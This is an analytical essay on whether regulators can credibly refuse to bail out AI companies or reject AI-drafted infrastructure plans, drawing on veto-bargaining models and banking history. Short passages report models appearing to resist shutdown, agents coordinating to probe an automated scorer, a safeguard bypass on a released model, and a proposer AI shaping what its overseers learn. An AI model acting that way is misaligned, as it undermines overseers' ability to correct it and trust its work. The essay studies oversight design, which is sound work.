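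On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies or financial firms exposed to them. It names the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital injections and debt guarantees (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). But the resolution only expresses an opinion. Manríquez (2026) points out in *‘Let Them Fail’* that it changes no law and that its sponsors must reintroduce it after the present Congress ends in January. Casar wants an early vote in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Senator Adam Schiff planned a resolution of his own, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

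The *No Bailout for Crypto Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would impose a binding ban on bailouts of companies that deal in digital assets. No similar bill for AI seems to have been introduced by early December.

Since 2010, as Manríquez explains, the law has barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending to save a single failing company. The Fed can still lend through programmes open to many borrowers, as it did in 2020, if its board and the Treasury secretary agree. The Treasury secretary can also use the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's approval. Neither option needs a new vote in Congress, so a promise about how Congress will vote doesn't cover either. The law leaves officials more freedom when many companies are in trouble than when one fails alone.

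Even if Congress made the House resolution binding, its wording would leave room to dispute which companies it covers. The resolution applies to "insolvent" companies, and a company that has run out of cash may insist that its assets are worth more than its debts. Economists still disagree about whether Lehman Brothers was solvent.

The resolution's sponsors also want to help workers, pension savers and poorer households if the industry crashes. If Congress set up that help beforehand, refusing to rescue the companies would harm fewer bystanders. This part of the resolution might therefore do more than its declaration against bailouts to make a refusal believable.

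### Whether other companies could take over

Sacks gave a reason why refusing a rescue would do little harm, which in the two-date model amounts to arguing that *d* is low. The argument works well if only one company fails.

Suppose five companies each serve a fifth of all users, and each can take on a quarter more users than it has. If one fails, the other four can take on all its users. If two fail, the remaining three can serve only 75% of users, and the other 25% have no service. If *d*, the harm from refusing a bailout, is the percentage of users without service, it is 0 after one failure and 25 after two. If a bailout does a harm of 20, as approving a bad plan did in the model, the government would refuse to rescue one company but would rescue two.

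This argument applies only when one company fails alone, so how often it matters depends on how closely the companies' fortunes are linked. If each of five companies had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, at least one would fail in about 23% of years, and in nine out of ten of those years only one would fail. If the companies only ever failed together, because of a shared shock, the argument would never apply.

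Leicht thinks the links are strong. Given OpenAI's many deals and the effect its failure would have on investors' confidence, he finds it hard to see how it could fail without dragging down the rest of the industry. Schiff reports that AI companies lost $500 billion in market value in the first six days of a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. This suggests that trouble at one company can spread, although a fall in share prices isn't a failure. The survivors might also lack the money to take over what the failed companies leave behind, as in the "too many to fail" model of banks.

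The government might still be able to refuse. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel with banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Leicht adds that much of the planned spending hasn't happened yet and that other businesses could use the data centres already built. In the example, nobody would lose service even if all five companies went bankrupt, as long as new owners kept the data centres running.

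Leicht also expects politics to work against a rescue. The US government saved Lockheed in 1971 for its military value and the carmakers in 2008–09 for their jobs, whereas OpenAI employs few people. AI is unpopular, and Quartz noted that opposition to a bailout united the White House with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of its best-known critics on the left. A crash might also weaken the case that AI is strategically vital, since people would ask why such an important industry had missed its revenue forecasts. This last point seems less certain, because a company can be very useful to its customers and still have borrowed too much.

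### Investors and users

An AI company's investors and lenders need it to stay solvent, while its users need its service to keep running. The service can continue even if the company becomes insolvent.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from customers, spends $8 billion on running its service and owes $5 billion in interest. It can't pay its debts, but the service brings in $2 billion more than it costs. A bankruptcy court could cut the debts and keep the service going, so investors would lose money while users might hardly notice. If the service instead cost $12 billion a year to run, the company would lose money even without the debts. A new owner would have to cut costs, raise prices or close the service, so refusing a rescue would hurt users too.

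It is unclear which example is closer to a real AI company. Warren's letter says that OpenAI lost more than three dollars for every dollar it made in the first half of 2025, but some of that money was probably spent on developing future models. A new owner could stop that work and keep the current models available.

| | Investors and lenders | Users |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | the company pays its debts | the service keeps running |
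| What helps if the company fails | savings or public aid that cushion the loss | new owners, or a competitor with spare capacity |
| Does Sacks's argument apply? | no, because a competitor won't repay the failed company's debts | yes, if few companies fail at once |

Sacks was right that users could often switch to another company, but that did not really answer the concern Schmid and Schiff later raised about losses spreading through the financial system.

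An AI company should, in one respect, be easier to let fail than a bank. A bank's depositors are both its lenders and its users, so when Silicon Valley Bank closed, companies lost access to the money they needed for wages. Most users of an AI system haven't lent its developer anything, so a court can impose losses on the developer's lenders without cutting off the users, provided someone pays the running costs in the meantime.

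### Refusing money and refusing a plan

A government that can refuse a company money may still find it hard to refuse a plan drafted by the company's AI system. Suppose an electricity network uses such a system to decide which power stations will run the next day. If the developer goes bankrupt, the government can refuse to rescue the developer while a court keeps the system running. But if the network's operators reject tomorrow's plan because it looks unsafe, they need another plan by midnight, even if the developer is solvent.

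A private buyer can replace the government in a rescue because money from one source is as good as money from another, but a plan has to suit a particular network on a particular day. The operators might be able to fall back on yesterday's plan or draft a simpler one themselves, in which case refusing would do much less harm than letting a large company fail. If they have lost the skill to do so, refusing could do much more harm.

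A company's need for money is also easier to recognize than a bad plan. Everyone can see a missed payment, even if they might disagree about whether the company is insolvent. An unsafe plan may look much like a safe one, especially if the operators rely on the AI system that produced it to check it.

Refusing to rescue an AI company and refusing an AI system's plan also affect different parties. An investor who expects no rescue has a reason to lend less or charge more. Rejecting a plan does the developer little harm unless its contract or reputation suffers, and the AI system has no money to lose. So even if investors believed a no-bailout promise, that would be weak evidence that plans would improve if an oversight body promised to reject bad ones.

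Sacks's argument partly applies to refusing AI plans. With five developers, the operators could ask another company's system for a plan, as long as it had the necessary data and wasn't likely to make the same mistake. But if the government kept its promise and let several developers fail, fewer would be left to ask, and the survivors' plans could become harder to refuse unless new developers replaced the ones that failed. Switzerland has a similar problem now that UBS is its only global bank.

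## Can an oversight body bind itself to reject AI-drafted plans?

Suppose an AI system drafts a region's electricity plan each year, setting out which power stations will run, which will close and how much spare capacity to keep for a cold winter. A board of officials can approve or reject the plan, but can't amend it or ask anyone else for another. If the board rejects it, the network has to run on last year's plan, which no longer fits its power stations. The system's developer earns a share of any savings, so it profits most from bad plans, which in this example are plans that leave too little spare capacity.

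### How a poor fallback helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this kind of choice. In their model, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The official wants to spend as much as possible, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. A school superintendent, for example, may believe that the community needs better schools. If voters reject the budget, spending goes to a fallback level that the law set in advance.

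Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 50 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 40, she will approve anything up to 60, because 60 is as far from 50 as 40 is. If the fallback is 20, she will approve up to 80, and if it is zero, up to 100. If other people could make rival proposals, she could hold out for 50 in every case.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on the new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would be the same whatever state the old one was in, as long as replacing it was worthwhile. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a replacement cheaper than the one they approve.

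They also warned against a reform that Congress was then considering, which would have made federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but if nobody could accept an agency closing, that agency could ask for more when the alternative was a budget of zero.

School budgets in Oregon are a long way from AI, but they provide fairly direct evidence that a better fallback makes it easier to say no. Districts needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount based on their 1916 budgets, and for many districts that amount was zero. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large districts used these poor fallbacks to get more spending than the typical voter wanted. From 1987 to 1990, districts could keep at least the previous year's spending if voters said no. Corcoran,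 Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

For the electricity board, the harm from falling back on last year's plan is 100d, where d is the region's dependence on the new plan. A board that judges each plan as it comes will approve any plan that would do less harm. It therefore accepts harm of up to 10 when d is 0.1, and up to 50 when d is 0.5.

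The two-date model allowed only one bad plan, with a harm of 20, so the result dropped suddenly once d passed 0.2. A proposer that can adjust the harm has no reason to wait for that point. It can start with a small cut to spare capacity while dependence is low and cut a little more each year as dependence grows, always staying just below what the board will tolerate. The board might then never see a plan much worse than the one before.

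Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official can't change the fallback, but an electricity plan can. If this year's plan closes an old power station, next year's fallback will be worse. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which one person makes a series of proposals, fitting each to whatever passed before. Under fairly broad conditions she gets her favourite outcome wherever the series began, even though the voters can see what she is doing. A board that checks only whether each plan improves on the fallback could likewise end up far from where it started.

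### When a binding promise helps

A body with a veto can sometimes gain bargaining power by committing in advance to how it will use that veto. *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* (Ingberman and Yao, 1991) showed that a US president who can make clear-cut commitments can counter Congress's advantage from writing the bills. The electricity board could similarly try to commit itself to rejecting every bad plan, whatever the fallback. Whether this is wise depends on what the commitment changes before a plan arrives.

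Suppose d is 0.5 and there is again a single kind of bad plan, with an approved good plan worth +10, an approved bad one −20 and a refusal −50. In the two-date model, a proposer that responded to the commitment might still submit a bad plan by mistake, with probability e. The bound board can then expect 10 − 60e, against −20 without the commitment, so binding is better if e is below one half. If the proposer could adjust the harm, the board without a commitment would end up close to −50, and binding would be better for nearly any e.

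Now suppose that nobody is responding to the board at all. A share e of the plans is bad because the system makes errors, and it will be the same whatever the board promises. The bound board again gets 10 − 60e. A board that decides case by case would approve everything and get

10(1 − e) − 20e = 10 − 30e.

This is better for any e above zero. Here the commitment prevents no bad plans, and it turns each loss of 20 into a loss of 50. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of letting AI agents bind themselves, and a board of people could make the same mistake.

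A commitment might also affect how much the region comes to depend on the plans. Suppose people believe the promise and keep their own fallbacks, so that d stays at 0.1. Refusing a bad plan then causes a loss of only 10, and the board gets 10 − 20e − B, where B is the benefits the region gives up by relying less on the system. Binding is better than deciding case by case at d = 0.5 if B is less than 10e.

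| What the promise changes | Bound board | Board that decides case by case | Results if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer drafts good plans, except by mistake | 10 − 60e | −20 | −2 against −20 |
| Nothing | 10 − 60e | 10 − 30e | −2 against 4 |
| Dependence stays at 0.1 | 10 − 20e − B | 10 − 30e | 6 − B against 4 |

So the same commitment can be very valuable or simply harmful, depending on whether anybody will behave differently because of it. The board needs to know whether they will, because its own rules do not determine the commitment's value.

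### Who might respond

The AI system itself can respond to a promise to refuse only if the board's likely answer affects what it drafts. If its training rewarded approved plans, it may have learned to produce whatever the board usually approves. But it would have learned this from past decisions, so a new promise would have little effect until the board had refused a few times. A more capable system might take the board's rules into account directly.

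There is some evidence that AI systems behave strategically towards their overseers, but it is easy to misread. In some experiments, models appeared to resist shutdown in order to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models more clearly how to comply, the resistance disappeared completely. Conflicting instructions had apparently confused these models.

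The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are harder to explain in this way. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Outside investigators thought the main aim was to find out how an automated scorer graded the agents' work. A board that approves plans also grades an AI system's work, and the agents' attempt to get round the scorer isn't very encouraging for a board that hopes to deter bad plans.

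The developer is a more familiar kind of proposer. It can read the board's promise, and can retrain or test the system if it would lose money or its contract when plans are rejected. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreigners from using it because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It disputed the order but also trained a new filter that blocked the method, and the model was available again by July 1. This refusal did lead to a better proposal, but people could easily tolerate it because hardly anyone could have come to depend on the model in three days.

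The organisations that decide how far to rely on the plans may matter most, since their choices determine d. They resemble the people who choose whether to build on the flood plain. Suppose many local network companies each decide whether to keep human planners, who could take over if the board rejected a plan. The planners cost 1 a year in total and cut the harm of a rejection from 50 to 10. The companies bear a quarter of any harm, and their customers bear the rest.

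If a fifth of plans are bad and the companies expect the board to reject those plans, having planners saves the companies a quarter of 40 in one year out of five, or 2 a year on average, so they keep the planners. If the companies expect the board to approve everything, they would be paying the planners for nothing, so they dismiss them.

Either expectation is correct, because the board would rather reject a bad plan when the planners are in place and d is 0.1, but would rather approve it when they are not and d is 0.5. Farhi and Tirole found the same pattern in banks' decisions about reserves. Society does slightly better with the planners, getting 5 after paying for them, compared with 4 without them.

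However, if the board binds itself and the companies don't believe it, the result is −2. Compared with deciding case by case at d = 0.5, binding gains 1 if the companies believe the promise and loses 6 if they don't, so the board would need to be about 86% sure of being believed for binding to be worthwhile. The companies are presumably more likely to believe the promise if the board makes it while the planners still have their jobs.

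If a single company ran the whole network, it could work out that letting the planners go would force the board to approve. Without planners, it would bear a quarter of the harm from bad plans that the board approved, or 1 a year on average. With planners, it would pay 1 for them and bear 0.5 as its share of the harm from rejections, for a total of 1.5. It would therefore let them go, unless the board really could not give way. An announcement might be enough for many small companies, if they believed it, but one large company would respond only to a commitment.

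### What is known about reluctance to stop AI systems

Several recent works argue that people who depend on an AI system may be unwilling to stop it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety engineering to systems that include AI. In one of their scenarios, the people in charge recognise that they should shut down or restrict a system, but don't. They may need the revenue, essential services may rely on the system, powerful investors may object, or managers may have staked their reputations on it.

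Replacing a manager who is protecting his reputation might help, but a more public-spirited successor would still hesitate to interrupt essential services.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar argument about organisations that still have the legal right and physical access needed to switch a system off, but have no workable alternative to it. It adds that people may gradually lose the knowledge and resources needed to manage without the system. Both works describe how this could happen but offer no evidence of how often it does.

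In Perez's data, two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 incidents in which AI had done harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis. Perez attributes this to a lack of authority or means rather than to dependence. People mostly lacked the legal authority to step in when the harm came from deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, and mostly lacked the technical means when it came from vehicles, robots and other systems that act on their own. The electricity board has the authority to reject a plan, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of whether it would do so.

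The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic is more direct evidence. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department was using Claude to analyse intelligence in a system called Maven. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift some restrictions on military use, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer said in March it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

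The department planned to stop using Claude by the end of August, but it had built Claude into several systems and finished about two months late, according to the Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). In September officials were still moving classified work to other models, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the process as fast-tracked. Scientific American explains that staff had to remove Claude from each system piece by piece, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could handle secret material.

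The change seems to have done little damage. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir works for the military and would be unlikely to say otherwise, but no one seems to have reported a serious disruption either.

This suggests that the harm from a refusal depends heavily on how quickly it must take effect. If the department had switched Claude off in February, d might have been high. Over eight months it could bring in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and d fell. It could wait because the dispute was over the terms of use and it had no objection to Claude's analysis. A board that has just found a dangerous flaw in this winter's electricity plan can't keep using the plan for eight months while it looks for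 another supplier.

The refusal also did not persuade the developer, Anthropic, to lift the restrictions. Anthropic went to court instead. If a developer values something more than a particular customer, even a completely credible threat of refusal will not change what it offers.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

A rejected plan can be redrafted, whereas a bank in the middle of a run may not survive the weekend. This could make refusal much cheaper. If refusing costs 50 over a whole year, a week without a new plan costs about 1. Suppose a good plan arrives after a fraction t of the year. Refusing is then worth

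10(1 − t) − 50t = 10 − 60t,

which is better than approving the bad plan as long as t is below one half. The board could wait almost six months and still be right to refuse. It would need reason to believe that the next draft would be better, and the calculation is no help with tomorrow's operating schedule, which the network needs by midnight.

The prospect of another draft also changes how both sides bargain. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) study a proposer who doesn't know exactly what the other side wants and can keep making offers. A patient board may turn down a tolerable plan in the hope of a better one. The proposer then has to moderate its offers, and in some cases the board ends up with roughly the plan it wanted.

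But being able to send a plan back doesn't always protect the board, because the proposer can use a rejection to learn the board's preferences. Suppose plans run from 0, the fallback, to 100, the proposer's favourite. A strict board would like 40 and a lenient one 60, and the proposer doesn't know which it faces. Either board would accept 80. The proposer could instead start with 20 and make clear that it will offer only 100 after that. A strict board accepts 20, because it would reject 100 and end up with the fallback, which it likes less than 20. A lenient board is willing to refuse 20, because 20 and 100 are equally far from 60. Its refusal reveals that it is lenient, and it ends up with 100. The proposer does better this way than by offering 80 if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the board is lenient.

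Rejecting an electricity plan also doesn't set off anything quite like a run by creditors. When a government refuses to rescue one bank, depositors at others may panic, and officials in 2008 and 2023 had only days to guess how far the panic would spread. Engineers can estimate in advance how the electricity network would cope with a rejection, so the board should have a better idea of d than a finance ministry does.

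The difference is smaller if many regions use the same system. If one board found a dangerous flaw, others would have good reason to reject their own plans, and they might all need spare power and experienced planners in the same week. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of using many similar AI agents.

A more serious difference is that the board may not recognise a bad plan. Suppose it spots a fraction r of them. As in the two-date model, the proposer gains 2 from an approved bad plan, 1 from an approved good plan and nothing from a refusal. It will submit a bad plan whenever 2(1 − r) is greater than 1, or r is below one half. A bound board that spots 40% of bad plans therefore does not deter the proposer. It loses 50 on each bad plan it refuses and 20 on each one it misses, for an average loss of 32. A board that never refused would lose only 20. If the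 bound board could spot 60%, the proposer would submit good plans and the board would gain 10. Until the board can spot more than half of bad plans, binding itself leaves it worse off, and slightly better inspection increases the loss because the board refuses more bad plans without deterring them.

The proposer may also influence what the board knows. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to a proposer who can choose what information to reveal before the vote. Suppose the proposer wants a change of 100, and the best change for the board is equally likely to be +60 or −20. If the board doesn't know which, it goes by the average of 20 and approves up to 40. If the proposer truthfully reveals the answer, the board approves 100 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so the proposer gets 50 on average rather than 40. An AI system that decides which forecasts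 to attach to its plan could gain in the same way, without deceiving anyone.

Finally, banks and their creditors plainly respond to incentives, while an AI system that drafts plans may not. The board may have to decide whether to bind itself without knowing. Let s be the chance that the proposer is strategic, in the sense that it would submit bad plans to a board that can give way and good ones, apart from mistakes, to a board that can't. Otherwise a share e of its plans is bad regardless. At d = 0.5, binding is better if

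s > e/(1 − e).

If a fifth of plans would be bad by mistake, a chance of more than one in four is enough. This threshold is fairly low because giving way to a strategic proposer causes such a large loss, but it rises with dependence. At d = 1, where refusing causes a loss of 100, the chance has to be more than two in three.

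## Ways to make a refusal believable and how they have fared

So far the electricity board could only choose whether to bind itself, with the rest of its situation fixed. Governments that wanted to stop rescuing banks also tried to change the situation. In the two-date model, approving a bad plan does a harm of 20 and refusing it a harm of 100d. Suppose the body also loses F if it gives way, perhaps because its members would be disgraced. It then refuses whenever

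100d < 20 + F.

Most remedies either raise F or lower d. A few make giving way impossible, and one works on what proposers expect.

| Remedy in banking | What it changes | Counterpart for the electricity board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on emergency lending | giving way becomes impossible | a law under which an unsafe plan has no effect |
| A stricter decision-maker | F | an outside supervisor |
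| An exception that is costly to use | F, up to a limit | a public override by named officials |
| Reputation | F, through later years | a record of refusing bad plans |
| Waiting to learn how far the trouble extends | what proposers expect | rejecting the first faulty plan while other developers can help |
| Resolution plans and loss-absorbing debt | d | a maintained fallback, a second planner, rehearsals |
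| Limits on debt and size | d | a cap on dependence |

### Taking away the power to give way

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish measures that penalize breaking a promise from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make breaking it very difficult or impossible. A penalty may stop deterring a country that becomes much stronger, because the country could gain far more by breaking the promise. Greater dependence also weakens a penalty in the two-date model. If F is 40, the body refuses at d = 0.5 but gives way once d passes 0.6.

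The Dodd-Frank Act took away some powers to rescue banks. It stopped the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing firm and required the FDIC to get approval from Congress before guaranteeing bank debt as widely as it had in 2008. In March 2020 the CARES Act, Congress's pandemic relief law, allowed the FDIC to guarantee business payment accounts until the end of the year and suspended a ban on using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve used its existing powers to offer all banks loans against safe bonds at face value, so a bond with a market price of 85 could secure a loan of 100. The limits probably make it harder to favour one firm, but they have not stopped the authorities from helping many at once.

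An oversight body could ask for a law under which an unsafe plan has no legal effect. Someone would still have to enforce that law, which in the United States often means asking a judge for an injunction, an order to stop. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court required anyone seeking a permanent injunction to show, among other things, that the balance of hardships justifies it and that it would not harm the public interest. *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (Boudreaux, 2025) argues that this ruling made it uncertain whether courts will grant injunctions even against ongoing violations of environmental law. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training because it judged that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the injury to marine life.

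Even if a law is meant to exclude the harm of stopping a plan from the decision, a judge may take that harm into account. If a bad plan would do 20 units of harm and stopping it would do 50, the developer has a strong argument against an injunction. Courts do not always weigh hardship in this way. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, holding that Congress had already settled the question in the Endangered Species Act, but Congress exempted the dam the following year.

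Courts can also block a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. As Perez recounts, a court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An estimate of d that counts only the activity lost during a halt may therefore be too low.

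### Handing the decision to someone stricter

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. The same idea works in the two-date model. An official who gives the harm of a bad plan triple weight compares 100d with 60 instead of 20, so she refuses up to d = 0.6. At d = 0.5, the proposer foresees her refusal and submits a good plan. Rogoff opposed appointing a central banker who cares only about inflation, because such a person would do too little to help the economy after a shock.

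Many countries have since made their central banks more independent. Alesina and Summers (1993) found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no noticeably worse growth. Countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to choose an independent central bank, so independence may not explain all of the difference in inflation.

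Delegation has often made refusals to rescue banks less believable. Legislatures gave much of the decision to central banks and supervisors whose job is to keep the financial system stable, and these officials may well mind the harm from a refusal more than the public does.

For AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose an outside supervisor inside each leading laboratory. The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees and could stop three things:

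- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. The laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor.

This could relieve the pressure on assessors that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. In the earlier example, the company lost 60 from a long pause, so its assessors acted only on a chance of danger above 60%. A supervisor who felt a tenth of that loss would act on any chance above 6%. But withdrawing a model would still harm its users, so even an independent supervisor would hesitate to do it if they cared about hospitals that rely on the model. The first two stops avoid much of this problem because they apply before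 anyone can depend on the new model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support the design with theory and historical parallels, but accept that none of the theories shows it would work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The group also accepts that a laboratory could withdraw from its contract when a stop threatens years of work, which is when the contract matters most. They expect that a law will eventually be necessary. Until then, they suggest that the stops on training and release should take effect only when enough laboratories have signed, so that the first to sign does not fall behind alone.

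### An exception with a price

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) added an escape clause to Rogoff's idea. Politicians appoint a strict central banker but can overrule him if they accept a penalty. If the penalty is 40 in the two-date model, politicians who share society's aims will overrule him only when d is above 0.6, because giving way saves more than 40 only above that level. In Lohmann's model they never overrule him, because in extreme conditions he gives way just enough to prevent it.

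New Zealand adopted something similar in 1989. Its government could set aside the central bank's inflation target for up to a year, but only by a public order. No government appears to have used the power, which fits Lohmann's prediction but could also mean that no shock was severe enough.

Officials who use the systemic risk exception in American bank law face few lasting consequences, because other banks pay for the losses. The electricity board could make its officials more reluctant to grant an exception by requiring them to vote for it publicly, by name, and answer to an inquiry afterwards. If the personal consequences were too severe, however, they might protect themselves by refusing even in a real emergency.

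Two American proposals for stopping AI systems treat the harm of a shutdown differently. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, but the argument against a shutdown gets stronger as dependence on the model grows. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a shutdown order and would get an answer within five days. Perez notes that the order would stay in force in the meantime.

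### Reputation

An institution may keep a promise because breaking it would make people doubt its later promises. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) studied a government that, for this reason, resists the temptation to create inflation. They found that reputation could usually support only a compromise between the best policy and the one the government would choose under discretion.

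Suppose a plan arrives every year and d is 0.5. Approving a bad plan this year saves the board 30. If proposers then stop believing the board will refuse, they submit bad plans in later years too, and in each of those years society loses 20 instead of gaining 10, a difference of 30. If the board values each year at 95% of the one before, the loss from one year of lost trust is 28.5 in today's terms, slightly less than the 30 saved, so the board would still approve the bad plan. The loss from two years is about 55.6, so it would refuse.

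Bank crises are rare. If a government's promise to refuse is tested only once every 20 years, the permanent loss of everyone's trust has a present value of only about 17, so the government gives way. A body that reviews plans every year therefore has more reason than a finance ministry to protect its reputation.

The board still needs bad plans to refuse, and refusals at d = 0.1 are weak evidence of what it would do at d = 0.5. The model also doesn't determine how long distrust would last. Patell and Guest also point out that officials and their aims change. A proposer who trusts the present board may have less reason to trust the next one.

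### Waiting to learn how far the trouble extends

Nosal and Ordoñez argue in *Uncertainty as Commitment* (2013) that a government's ignorance can partly substitute for a commitment. When one bank gets into trouble, the government may not know whether the problem is isolated or affects the whole system. A healthy bank can take over the failing one if the problem is isolated, but only a rescue will help if it is systemic.

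Suppose a needless rescue wastes 4, letting the first bank fail in a systemic crisis wastes 10, and the chance that the crisis is systemic is q. The government will wait and learn more if

10q < 4(1 − q),

or q is below about 29%. The first bank then fails without a rescue, although later ones may get help. No bank wants to be first, so each keeps slightly more cash than its competitors. In the simplest version of the model, this competition continues until the banks are as careful as they would be if the government could bind itself.

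Here the officials themselves don't know what they are facing, whereas under Corrigan's constructive ambiguity they keep creditors guessing about what officials will do.

The effect is weaker if bad luck can make even a careful bank fail first. It may also disappear if banks insure each other against isolated losses, because the government can then infer what kind of crisis it faces from when a bank runs out of cash. More banks make the effect stronger, but one very large bank can spoil it. No competitor could take over such a bank, so it expects a rescue even if it fails first. Smaller banks then need to be only slightly more careful than the large one.

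Nosal and Ordoñez suggest that this kind of uncertainty partly explains the decision on Lehman. They also cite Continental Illinois, but officials there did not wait, so uncertainty can favour a rescue if waiting looks dangerous enough.

If several developers drafted electricity plans for different regions, a board that found a flaw in one plan might reject it and ask another developer for help, so no developer would want to be the first caught. As with the banks, this would work poorly if one developer served most regions and nobody could replace it.

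### Making a refusal less harmful

Large American banks have to write resolution plans explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without public money. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Later that year they restricted Wells Fargo's expansion because it had not corrected its plan. Regulators can refuse a bank more easily at this stage, while it is healthy and nobody's deposits are at risk. The eight largest American banking groups must also have capital and long-term debt equal to at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, so that they can absorb losses.

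Such preparations have a mixed record in Europe. In June 2017 the authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that was running out of cash, and sold it overnight to Santander for one euro. Later that month Italy spent about €5 billion on winding up two banks in the Veneto region, whose senior bondholders lost nothing. Both countries had the same European rules, but Santander bought Popular without public help, while the buyer in Italy would not go ahead without it. In 2023 Switzerland had the plan and the bonds but chose not to use them.

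For the electricity board, the equivalent is a fallback plan that someone keeps up to date. If there is only one kind of bad plan, with a harm of 20, the fallback only has to bring the harm of refusing below 20. Keeping hospitals, water and heating running might be enough. But if the developer can adjust its plans, a better fallback is worth having because it reduces the harm the board will tolerate.

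Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption. The supervising authority would keep its own plan for working without the systems it might order stopped.

A second planning system would give the board the rival proposal that Romer and Rosenthal's voters lacked. The second system's value depends on how often both systems make the same mistake. If a fifth of plans are bad and the errors are independent, then when the first plan is bad, the second will be good four times out of five. If the systems share three-quarters of their errors, it will be good at most one time in four. Buying from two companies would not help much if both had built their systems on the same model.

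### Practising refusals

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the power to stop an AI system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They want each laboratory to name the person who can stop a system and to report whether anyone has used or tested that power under independent observation. They would rather know how many decisions changed after someone objected, and don't treat a high number of stops as a sign of good control.

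Some evidence from simpler machines suggests that drawing attention to a stop button helps. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man for more than twenty minutes while people walked past the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling passengers to use the buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The faster response is encouraging, though two incidents don't prove that the campaign worked.

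Airline pilots are a less encouraging example. They train to abandon landings, but do so in only about 3% of the unstable approaches where the rules require it. A tested procedure for stopping is also useless if nobody recognises the danger. In 2014, four workers died at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas that had a tested shutdown procedure but poor gas detection. The control room took about forty minutes to realise there was an emergency.

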